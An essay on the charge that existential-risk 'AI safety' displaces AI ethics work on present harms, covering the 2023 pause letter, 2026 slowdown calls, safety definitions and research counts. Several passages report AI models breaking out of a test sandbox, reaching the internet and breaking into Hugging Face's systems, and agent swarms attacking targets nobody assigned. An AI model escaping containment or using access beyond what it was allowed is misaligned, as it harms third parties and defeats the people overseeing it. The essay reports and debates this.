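# The charge that existential-risk "AI safety" co-opts and displaces work on present harms

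## Who are the critics, and how did they answer the calls to slow AI in 2023 and 2026?

Two research communities that study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) have been publicly at odds since about 2022. People in AI ethics study how AI systems harm people and groups, such as through discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. People in AI safety, in the sense disputed here, try to prevent humans from losing control of very capable AI or using it to cause a catastrophe. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and the risk of either is called existential risk, or x-risk. Engineers have long used "safety" more broadly, to mean preventing any system from injuring people, and the dispute is heated partly because of that older meaning.

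Some AI ethics scholars charge that researchers worried about catastrophe took over the word "safety", and that their warnings draw attention, money and regulation away from present harms. The critics use "present harms" to mean damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, surveillance, exploited data workers and pollution.

Many researchers worry about both present harms and existential risk, or work on problems that matter to both, such as how to test a model before its release, so they do not divide neatly into two camps. Some of them made this point in a public statement titled "Views on AI aren't binary". Still, the people who make the charge are a recognisable group, and four names recur.

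Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to bring more Black researchers into the field. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, writes about what a program can and cannot learn from text alone. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, helped organise staff protests at Google when she worked there. Deborah Raji audits AI products, and her early work with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini measured how much worse commercial face-analysis software performed on darker-skinned women.

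### "Stochastic Parrots" and the break with Google

Gebru and Bender's "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), written with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, gave the critics their best-known phrase. It is about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. Companies were making these models larger every year, and the four authors asked whether the benefits of the extra size outweighed the drawbacks.

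Part of their answer was that training a large model takes a great deal of money and energy, and that the people who suffer most from a warming climate are seldom the people the models serve. They also argued that the training text comes mostly from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, so collecting more of it does not produce a fairer sample. A model can pick up racism from that text and repeat it. Gebru repeated this argument in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is heavily biased.

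The phrase "stochastic parrots" in the paper's title refers to a separate argument about meaning. The paper argues that a language model strings words together according to how probably they occur together, without reference to what they mean, and that the reader supplies the meaning. People assume there is a mind behind fluent language, which leads them to trust the output more than it deserves. Much of what the paper's authors later said about AI hype, their term for claims that overstate what AI systems can do or treat them as minds, builds on this argument.

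Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team at the time. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a last-minute video meeting in late November 2020 at which an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and her colleagues' names from it. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, and her employment ended within days. Google says she resigned, while Gebru says she was fired.

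Gebru concluded that companies will not regulate themselves without outside pressure. That view shaped the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded in December 2021. DAIR does its research with the communities that a technology affects and takes no direction from technology companies. She gave reasons for that independence in an interview by Satyanarayana (2026), *Timnit Gebru*, where she called current AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy", complained that researchers skip basics such as proper documentation, and said that the field's funding must come from somewhere other than corporations or the military.

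### The pause letter of March 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,100 notable people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed it by the time Popular Science published *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

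The letter's signatories asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

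The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", among other research. This was an odd use of a paper whose central claim is that people mistake language models for minds, and its authors objected within days. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that nobody could say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also said the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Her point about supporters had some basis, since the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

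On 31 March all four authors published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They began by agreeing with the letter's recommendation of provenance and watermarking systems, which mark synthetic text and images so that people can tell them from real ones. The four had proposed the same thing in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals and steered the discussion towards "imagined" digital minds. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the passage.

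The authors' objection to "hype" was about agency, meaning who or what people treat as acting. They argued that language which inflates a system's abilities and gives it human traits leads people to trust the outputs of a program like ChatGPT uncritically. It also shifts blame from the company to the machine. They responded that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

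They then blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They considered the institute longtermist, so such a letter from it did not surprise them, and they described its vision of the future as one of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru had already criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to longtermism, in a 2022 essay. They may be right about the institute, but longtermism does not fully explain the letter, because a programmer can fear losing control of AI within her own lifetime without having any opinion about trillions of digital people. The critics half concede this in their reply, where they express dismay at how many computing professionals had signed.

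Instead of a pause, the authors wanted regulation to require transparency and accountability and to curb exploitative labour practices. Companies would have to disclose the data and design behind their models and be accountable for their outputs. People already affected by AI, such as artists whose work went into training data and workers who filter disturbing outputs, would have a say. The authors saw the race to build ever larger systems as a series of business decisions, and rejected the letter's framing, in which the public could choose only how fast the race went.

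The reply was a little unfair to the letter, which also raised concerns about machines flooding information channels with propaganda and untruth and about automating away fulfilling jobs, neither of which requires a digital mind. But the critics had a stronger case against the remedy. Six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have done nothing for a low-paid data worker, or for a man whom the police arrested because face-recognition software misidentified him.

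### The warnings of September 2026

The next big call to slow down came from inside the companies. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

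Researchers had left with such warnings before. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, this time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. According to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

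Amodei (2026) published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and noted that earlier warnings had brought the company accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as did Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business. None of them proposed to stop, and Altman said that progress would remain rapid, only slower than it might have been.

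Other executives rejected the calls to slow AI. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said each company should make its own technology safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "we don't need any new laws". President Trump said that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen.

The background to all this was OpenAI's disclosure that, during testing, its models had broken out of their confined environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

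Gebru discussed the incident in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜"随机鹦鹉"论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit weaknesses in software and then tested them, and the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She said a proper sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running risky programs, would have prevented such access to the internet. She found it absurd to present the incident as super-powerful AI running out of control, and thought the useful question was why the testers had not secured their own test.

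Gebru thinks the companies gain from saying that superintelligence might either destroy humanity or cure disease and solve climate change, depending on whether the right people control it. Both claims advertise an enormously powerful product. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast with Duran (2026), she traced the pattern from the 2023 letter back to a similar one from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. She recalled that when she asked Musk that year whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She added that in 2026 the companies also had stock-market listings and defence contracts to think about.

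Gebru's most concrete accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held liable under existing laws. She told The Paper (澎湃新闻) that the ceremony was more like a performance.

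The record supports much of this. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Huang, who had just rejected a coordinated slowdown, stood beside Amodei and Musk at the announcement, which suggests that the standards required little of anyone. Musk had proposed that competitors review each other's models, because he doubted that government officials could judge them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that would probably need industry funding. But OpenAI said in September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and in November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These statements don't clear the companies, since a company can ask for a law and still hope to write it, but they make it hard to argue that the companies wanted only self-regulation.

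Gebru also distrusts the outside inspectors to whom Amodei offered access to Anthropic, including office badges and company laptops. She told 澎湃新闻 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gets money from effective altruists, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led an early funding round in Anthropic. She would prefer that experienced cybersecurity specialists check the companies' practices. Her objection holds whatever one thinks of extinction risk, because an auditor with ties to the company it audits is a problem in any industry.

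She is less hostile to slowing AI down than her reputation suggests, and favours leaving time for thorough testing. She objects to the phrase "slow AI" because it implies that AI can develop only through huge models and huge data centres, which leaves the public to debate only the pace. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. The four authors had said much the same in 2023.

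### Is powerful AI imaginary?

The critics' case in both years relies on a premise about what AI can do. In 2023 the four authors called the letter's digital minds imaginary, and in 2026 Gebru told Duran she was tired of explaining to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". This could mean that AI is nowhere near powerful enough to be dangerous in the way the companies describe, or, more weakly, that it is powerful but has no mind.

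The strong version has not held up in 2026. AI systems have proved famous open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked some of those proofs step by step. This matters particularly for the parrot argument, which held that human readers would supply a meaning the text lacked. A proof checker supplies no meaning. It accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones, however fluent the prose around them. When 澎湃新闻 asked about researchers who had left the laboratories and said that models were improving themselves, Gebru replied that she believes nothing such people say until they publish their data and code and face peer review. That is a fair demand to make of a claim about self-improvement, but a machine-checked proof already meets a stricter standard.

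The Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion, even on Gebru's account of it. A missing sandbox explains how the models reached the internet, but not how they then got into a real company's systems. Gebru's explanation is that training had taught them to exploit weaknesses, which assumes that the training worked. None of this confirms the larger fears. Amodei, who heads a company that sells the technology, worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, but one break-in cannot settle whether that forecast is right.

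The weaker version is better supported. Gebru says that developers have not changed the underlying mechanism since models like GPT-3, whatever they have added to it, and that nobody should expect output to be true merely because it is fluent. Her example, which the interviewer raised, is a US military AI system that mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material during a patrol at sea. The crew prepared to board the ship before an officer found that the report was AI-generated and wrong. A system can evidently be very good at one task and unreliable at another. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and supports developing advanced AI safely, shares part of the critics' complaint about attributing minds to AI. He wrote in September 2026 that treating Anthropic's model Claude as humanlike makes the risks worse. But whether a model understands anything is now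 a poor guide to what it can do, and the critics have often treated an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Their claim about responsibility does not depend on the answer to either question. Even if Amodei is right in every detail and the agents chose targets nobody had given them, OpenAI still trained them, ran the test and built the enclosure that failed. In many countries, the law makes people who work with explosives pay for the damage even when they took care, because explosives are powerful. By the same reasoning, the more capable a model is, the more responsibility its maker should bear. Gebru applied the principle to the ship as well. She would hold the company responsible if it promoted an error-prone product for such work, and the users responsible if they acted on a report they had not verified.

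Amodei accepts the starting point. In his November essay, he argued that decisions by developers and governments can raise or lower the danger. He proposes new legislation and evaluators inside the companies. Gebru says that the United States already had ways to hold the companies accountable, but that Trump instead gave them the privilege of regulating themselves.

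## Did research on catastrophic risk take over the word "safety"?

Part of the critics' case is that people worried about catastrophe took over the word "safety" and narrowed it until it no longer covered most of what goes wrong with AI. The definition matters because governments have founded safety institutes and companies publish safety policies, and what these cover depends on what their creators mean by "safety".

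Gebru made the claim in her 2022 essay for WIRED, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She wrote that effective altruists regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people at most tasks, as inevitable, and so try to make it a benevolent god rather than a devil. She said many of the same people were building large language models in a "race to the bottom". One of her examples was Galactica, which Meta took down three days after its public demo because people had got it to write antisemitic text and praise suicide. On this view, "AI safety" is a flattering name for a movement that helps to make unsafe products. Galactica is an odd example, though, because Meta has never had close ties to effective altruism, and its release suggests that a company can be careless without holding any theory about AGI.

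### What engineers mean by safety

Raji's objection is more technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) builds on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano and Amodei wrote with four colleagues. The 2016 paper covered accidents, in which a designer has a goal in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. It described five technical problems, and Raji and Dobbe compared three of them with real failures.

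In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a problem researchers call "absent supervision". Uber already had the obvious remedy, which is oversight. Its managers could check what the operators were doing but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too heavily.

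In the third case, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. No doctor had trusted the system enough to use it on a patient by the time the project closed.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers concentrate on what a developer can control inside a system and neglect the organisations around it. They also wanted the field to consider harms from making AI, such as the poor pay of people who label data. Gebru later made a similar complaint, that OpenAI's sandbox was inadequate. This is a good argument that "safety" was too narrow, but it doesn't show that anyone took the word over, because computer scientists writing for each other could easily have been this narrow without thinking about extinction.

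Khlaaf and West (2025) allege a takeover in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing what they mean. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

In that discipline, the first step is to decide how much risk society will bear. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers then have to show that a system stays within the limit. They do so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail at most once in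 every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and West found that AI companies use the term "safety case" much more loosely. Google DeepMind's policy describes using a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set. The companies' policies also include claims that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no number and don't define catastrophe. AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful, whereas in computer security it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds.

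Their strongest point is that AI companies both measure the risks of AI and decide whether to accept them. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that the public, through its representatives, decides whether to accept it. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe should find the companies' dual role at least as troubling as someone who doesn't.

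Khlaaf and West's account of who is to blame is less convincing. They write that "AI safety" proponents use existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to hurry AI into military use. Some executives may argue that way, but the researchers who signed the 2023 letter, or endorsed Coxon's warning in 2026, wanted to slow AI down. Khlaaf and West also set aside worries about what models might do by themselves as speculative. Yet they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in a hazardous way, and OpenAI's models had such an effect when they got into Hugging Face's systems.

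It is also hard to write a safety case for a general-purpose model, because it has no single use or setting. Khlaaf and West reply that this is why nobody should certify one in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a generic vehicle. This is sound advice for an air force choosing a model to help select targets, but it is less help to a company deciding whether to release a model that could teach a stranger to make a pathogen. Khlaaf and West accept that systematic safety thinking could improve the tests companies run for such abilities.

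Restoring the engineers' meaning would not bring in most of what AI ethics studies, either. Safety engineers try to protect lives, the environment and important assets. A biased program that rejects a loan application does real damage, but they would not ordinarily call it a safety failure. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) say that people seldom count fairness and accountability as AI safety problems because most such problems pose no direct threat to anyone's body or property. They also thought that today's ethical problems could become existential ones as AI grows more powerful. They were writing about extinction, and they called their subject "existential safety" to distinguish it from ordinary safety. At least some researchers on existential risk, then, were careful not to use "safety" as a name for their subject alone.

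### What company policies and government institutes cover

Most large AI developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) observes that these frameworks converge on the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination. If a model disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs, a typical framework would not require the company to act.

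NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. A company could leave discrimination out of its framework and still test for it elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove neglect. But these two examples show that a framework can include it. The other companies chose a narrower scope, and the critics are right that "safety" in their frameworks has come to mean protection from catastrophe.

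In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, the UK government (2025) gave biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were dealing with.

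People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Fortune (2025) reported his remark but noted that the institute had also looked at societal issues such as the manipulation of public opinion. DIGIT, a technology news site, said research on bias had been a core part of the institute's mission until then. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, replied that the government had explicitly cut bias out and had no clear plan to deal with it elsewhere.

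In June 2025, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was unchanged, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards speed and competitiveness.

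Carvao's phrase implies that the two quarrelling camps lost together, which seems about right. Ministers narrowed these remits, citing growth, crime and national security. Loss of control, which worries existential-risk researchers most, is missing from both Lutnick's examples and those in the British letter. Those researchers may have made the cut easier by encouraging governments to build institutes around extreme risks, and Hogarth's remark is consistent with this. But a movement that had taken over the word "safety" would have had little reason to want two governments to drop it.

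The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the British change as a turn towards defence, and Khlaaf and West reply that loose talk of safety had prepared the way. They quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and then praised reliable power plants. Power plants are reliable because of safety engineering, so in their view Vance could mock safety only because AI researchers had detached the word from its old meaning. The argument is ingenious, but a politician who dislikes regulation could mock safety even if the word had kept that meaning.

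### What researchers publish under the heading of safety

Silva and Oduro's main contribution is a count of research papers. They collected every paper in the main programmes of ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, and 69,290 of these had a usable abstract. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. They used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass discarded papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, and coded the rest in detail. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

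| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, rising most sharply between 2023 and 2024, and passed that of ethics in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled because the conferences grew.

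In published research, these figures count against the displacement claim that existential-risk work leaves less for work on present harms. Ethics had a slightly larger share of papers in 2025 than in 2020, so the share that safety gained came from other topics in machine learning. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety, since some students who chose one field could have chosen the other. A count of papers can't show whether it would have, and it doesn't measure jobs or grants.

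The results on co-option are mixed. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, study how to control an untrustworthy model, whether models scheme or deceive, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, or training models to behave as intended. Much of that work is useful for today's chatbots, whatever one thinks about extinction. Even if existential-risk researchers took over the word "safety", most of the people now publishing under it do not study catastrophe directly. The count of 28 understates the amount of research on catastrophic risk, because it excludes preprints and company reports, where a good deal of that research appears.

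The gap between 11% and 78% is less striking than it looks, because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists make a deadly virus could count as not mentioning harm to people. The figure in effect measures how often safety papers mention present social harms.

The definition of safety causes a larger problem. Silva and Oduro took theirs from the companies' frameworks and from published research agendas. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and it classifies most research on bias in language models as ethics. They admit that their finding that race research falls under ethics is therefore partly true by construction. They also measured how much research fits the companies' definition rather than how researchers use the word. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways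 Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had used a broader definition that includes robustness, meaning whether a system still works when conditions change. They labelled 1,882 papers as safety, and Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% of those in that class.

Silva and Oduro therefore added checks that do not depend on the class, the best of which concerns vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in terms of safety. The others include studies which found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Such a filter is a safety measure, and when it works badly for Black users, the measure has failed by any definition. Yet the researchers who found these failures published them as ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities.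 Silva and Oduro connect this to the movement's supposed roots in eugenics, but a simpler explanation is that researchers submit papers where they expect sympathetic reviewers.

The classification seems fairly dependable. A second language model agreed on which papers to keep in 98% of cases. It agreed less well on whether a paper's real concern was ethics or safety, scoring 0.46 out of 1 for agreement beyond chance. One of the two researchers judged 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 73% of them. A paper can also discuss race without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

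The table also bears out Raji and Dobbe's old complaint. The accident investigations they relied on examined deployed systems and the organisations running them, and fewer than one in a hundred safety papers does anything similar.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is the most direct reply to the co-option claim. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations, and kept 383 after reading them. They then sorted these by eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because someone mislabelled its training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary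 technological safety and that it is a mistake to equate it with preventing extinction.

The search was bound to produce some of that breadth because "robust" is a common word in machine learning, though they did exclude papers that showed no clear concern with safe AI. They also excluded papers too specific to one application, which Khlaaf and West would consider the real safety work. Their search ended just before the surge that Silva and Oduro found in 2024, so it shows that the field was broad up to 2023 but doesn't rule out that someone narrowed the word afterwards. They begin by regretting that public discussion had narrowed to existential risk, which they fear will exclude researchers and turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general. Their complaint is close to the critics' own, and they differ from Gebru mainly in wanting to reclaim the word.

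### How separate the two fields are

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, each group could easily use "safety" in its own way without either taking the word from the other. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, which they picked out with keywords and a language model from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

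Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the network rather than the dispute between the fields. More encouragingly, about half of the authors with two or more papers had written work that matched keywords from both fields.

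Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, the latter partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% were disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. That is too strong for what they measured, since someone writing about the inner workings of a neural network may have had no reason to mention discrimination.

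Of the 163 papers that did more, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Only about 1.5% of ethics papers made such attacks, though that was over four times the rate for safety papers. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, usually in passing.

Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to govern AI. They overlap most on human values, which about a third of both the connecting and the attacking papers discuss, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. The connecting papers take a method from safety, such as training a model on people's preferences, and raise the question of whose preferences it should learn. Some of the attacking papers express doubt that anyone can combine values that people disagree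 about into a single target.

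## Does talk of extinction take attention, money and law away from present harms?

AI ethics has kept its share of research papers while safety research has boomed, but papers are only one thing that a new worry could crowd out. The critics care more about the public's attention, funders' money and legislators' time. Written out in full, their distraction argument has four premises and a conclusion:

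1. AI systems already in use harm people, many of whom have little power.
2. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
3. Talk of extinction uses up some of what would otherwise go to those harms.
4. Harms that are certain and happening now deserve it more.

Therefore, people should resist talk of extinction.

Few critics spell out every step of the argument. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender state the conclusion in the title of their 2023 Scientific American essay, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", and argue for it at book length in "The AI Con" (2025). Raji's 2023 essay for The Atlantic is titled "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future". Buolamwini wrote that same year that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts both resources and legislators' attention.

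Whittaker's version of the charge is about justice as much as attention. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a 2023 Slate interview in which she said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk from these systems. She argued that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. This is a fair complaint against anyone who worries about extinction but dismisses wrongful arrests. It is weaker against the worry itself, because extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and a person can rank it first because of how many people would die, regardless of who they are.

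The charge needs evidence that talk of extinction takes attention, money and law that would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms. Hardly anyone denies that AI harms people now or that budgets are limited.

### Effect and intention

The critics sometimes conflate that premise with a claim about motive, that companies talk about extinction in order to divert attention. Whittaker suggested this in June 2023 when she said that someone was using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Lennard (2026) was more careful in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, written for The Intercept just after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown. She argued that such talk is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that everybody knows about, whatever the executives believe. She did find the timing suspicious,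 since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

Lennard's version is easier to defend, because a sincere warning can displace other news just as a cynical one can. The claim about motive is also harder to defend because some executives argue the other way. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made a similar complaint around the time of the British AI summit in 2023. Companies can evidently use the distraction argument for their own ends too.

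Both examples come from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the most careful philosophical reply to the critics. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. He and his co-authors think that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to want more of it. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products. That comparison partly supports the critics, who complain that AI executives play down the harm their products do today.

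### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of how talk of extinction affects ordinary people. Its three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

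Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
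|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Most of these results are evidence against the distraction argument. People who read about extinction became, if anything, a little more worried about what AI does now. The exception is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The paper's title is still slightly too strong, since Hoes and Gilardi report mixed effects and no *consistent* evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic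 Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

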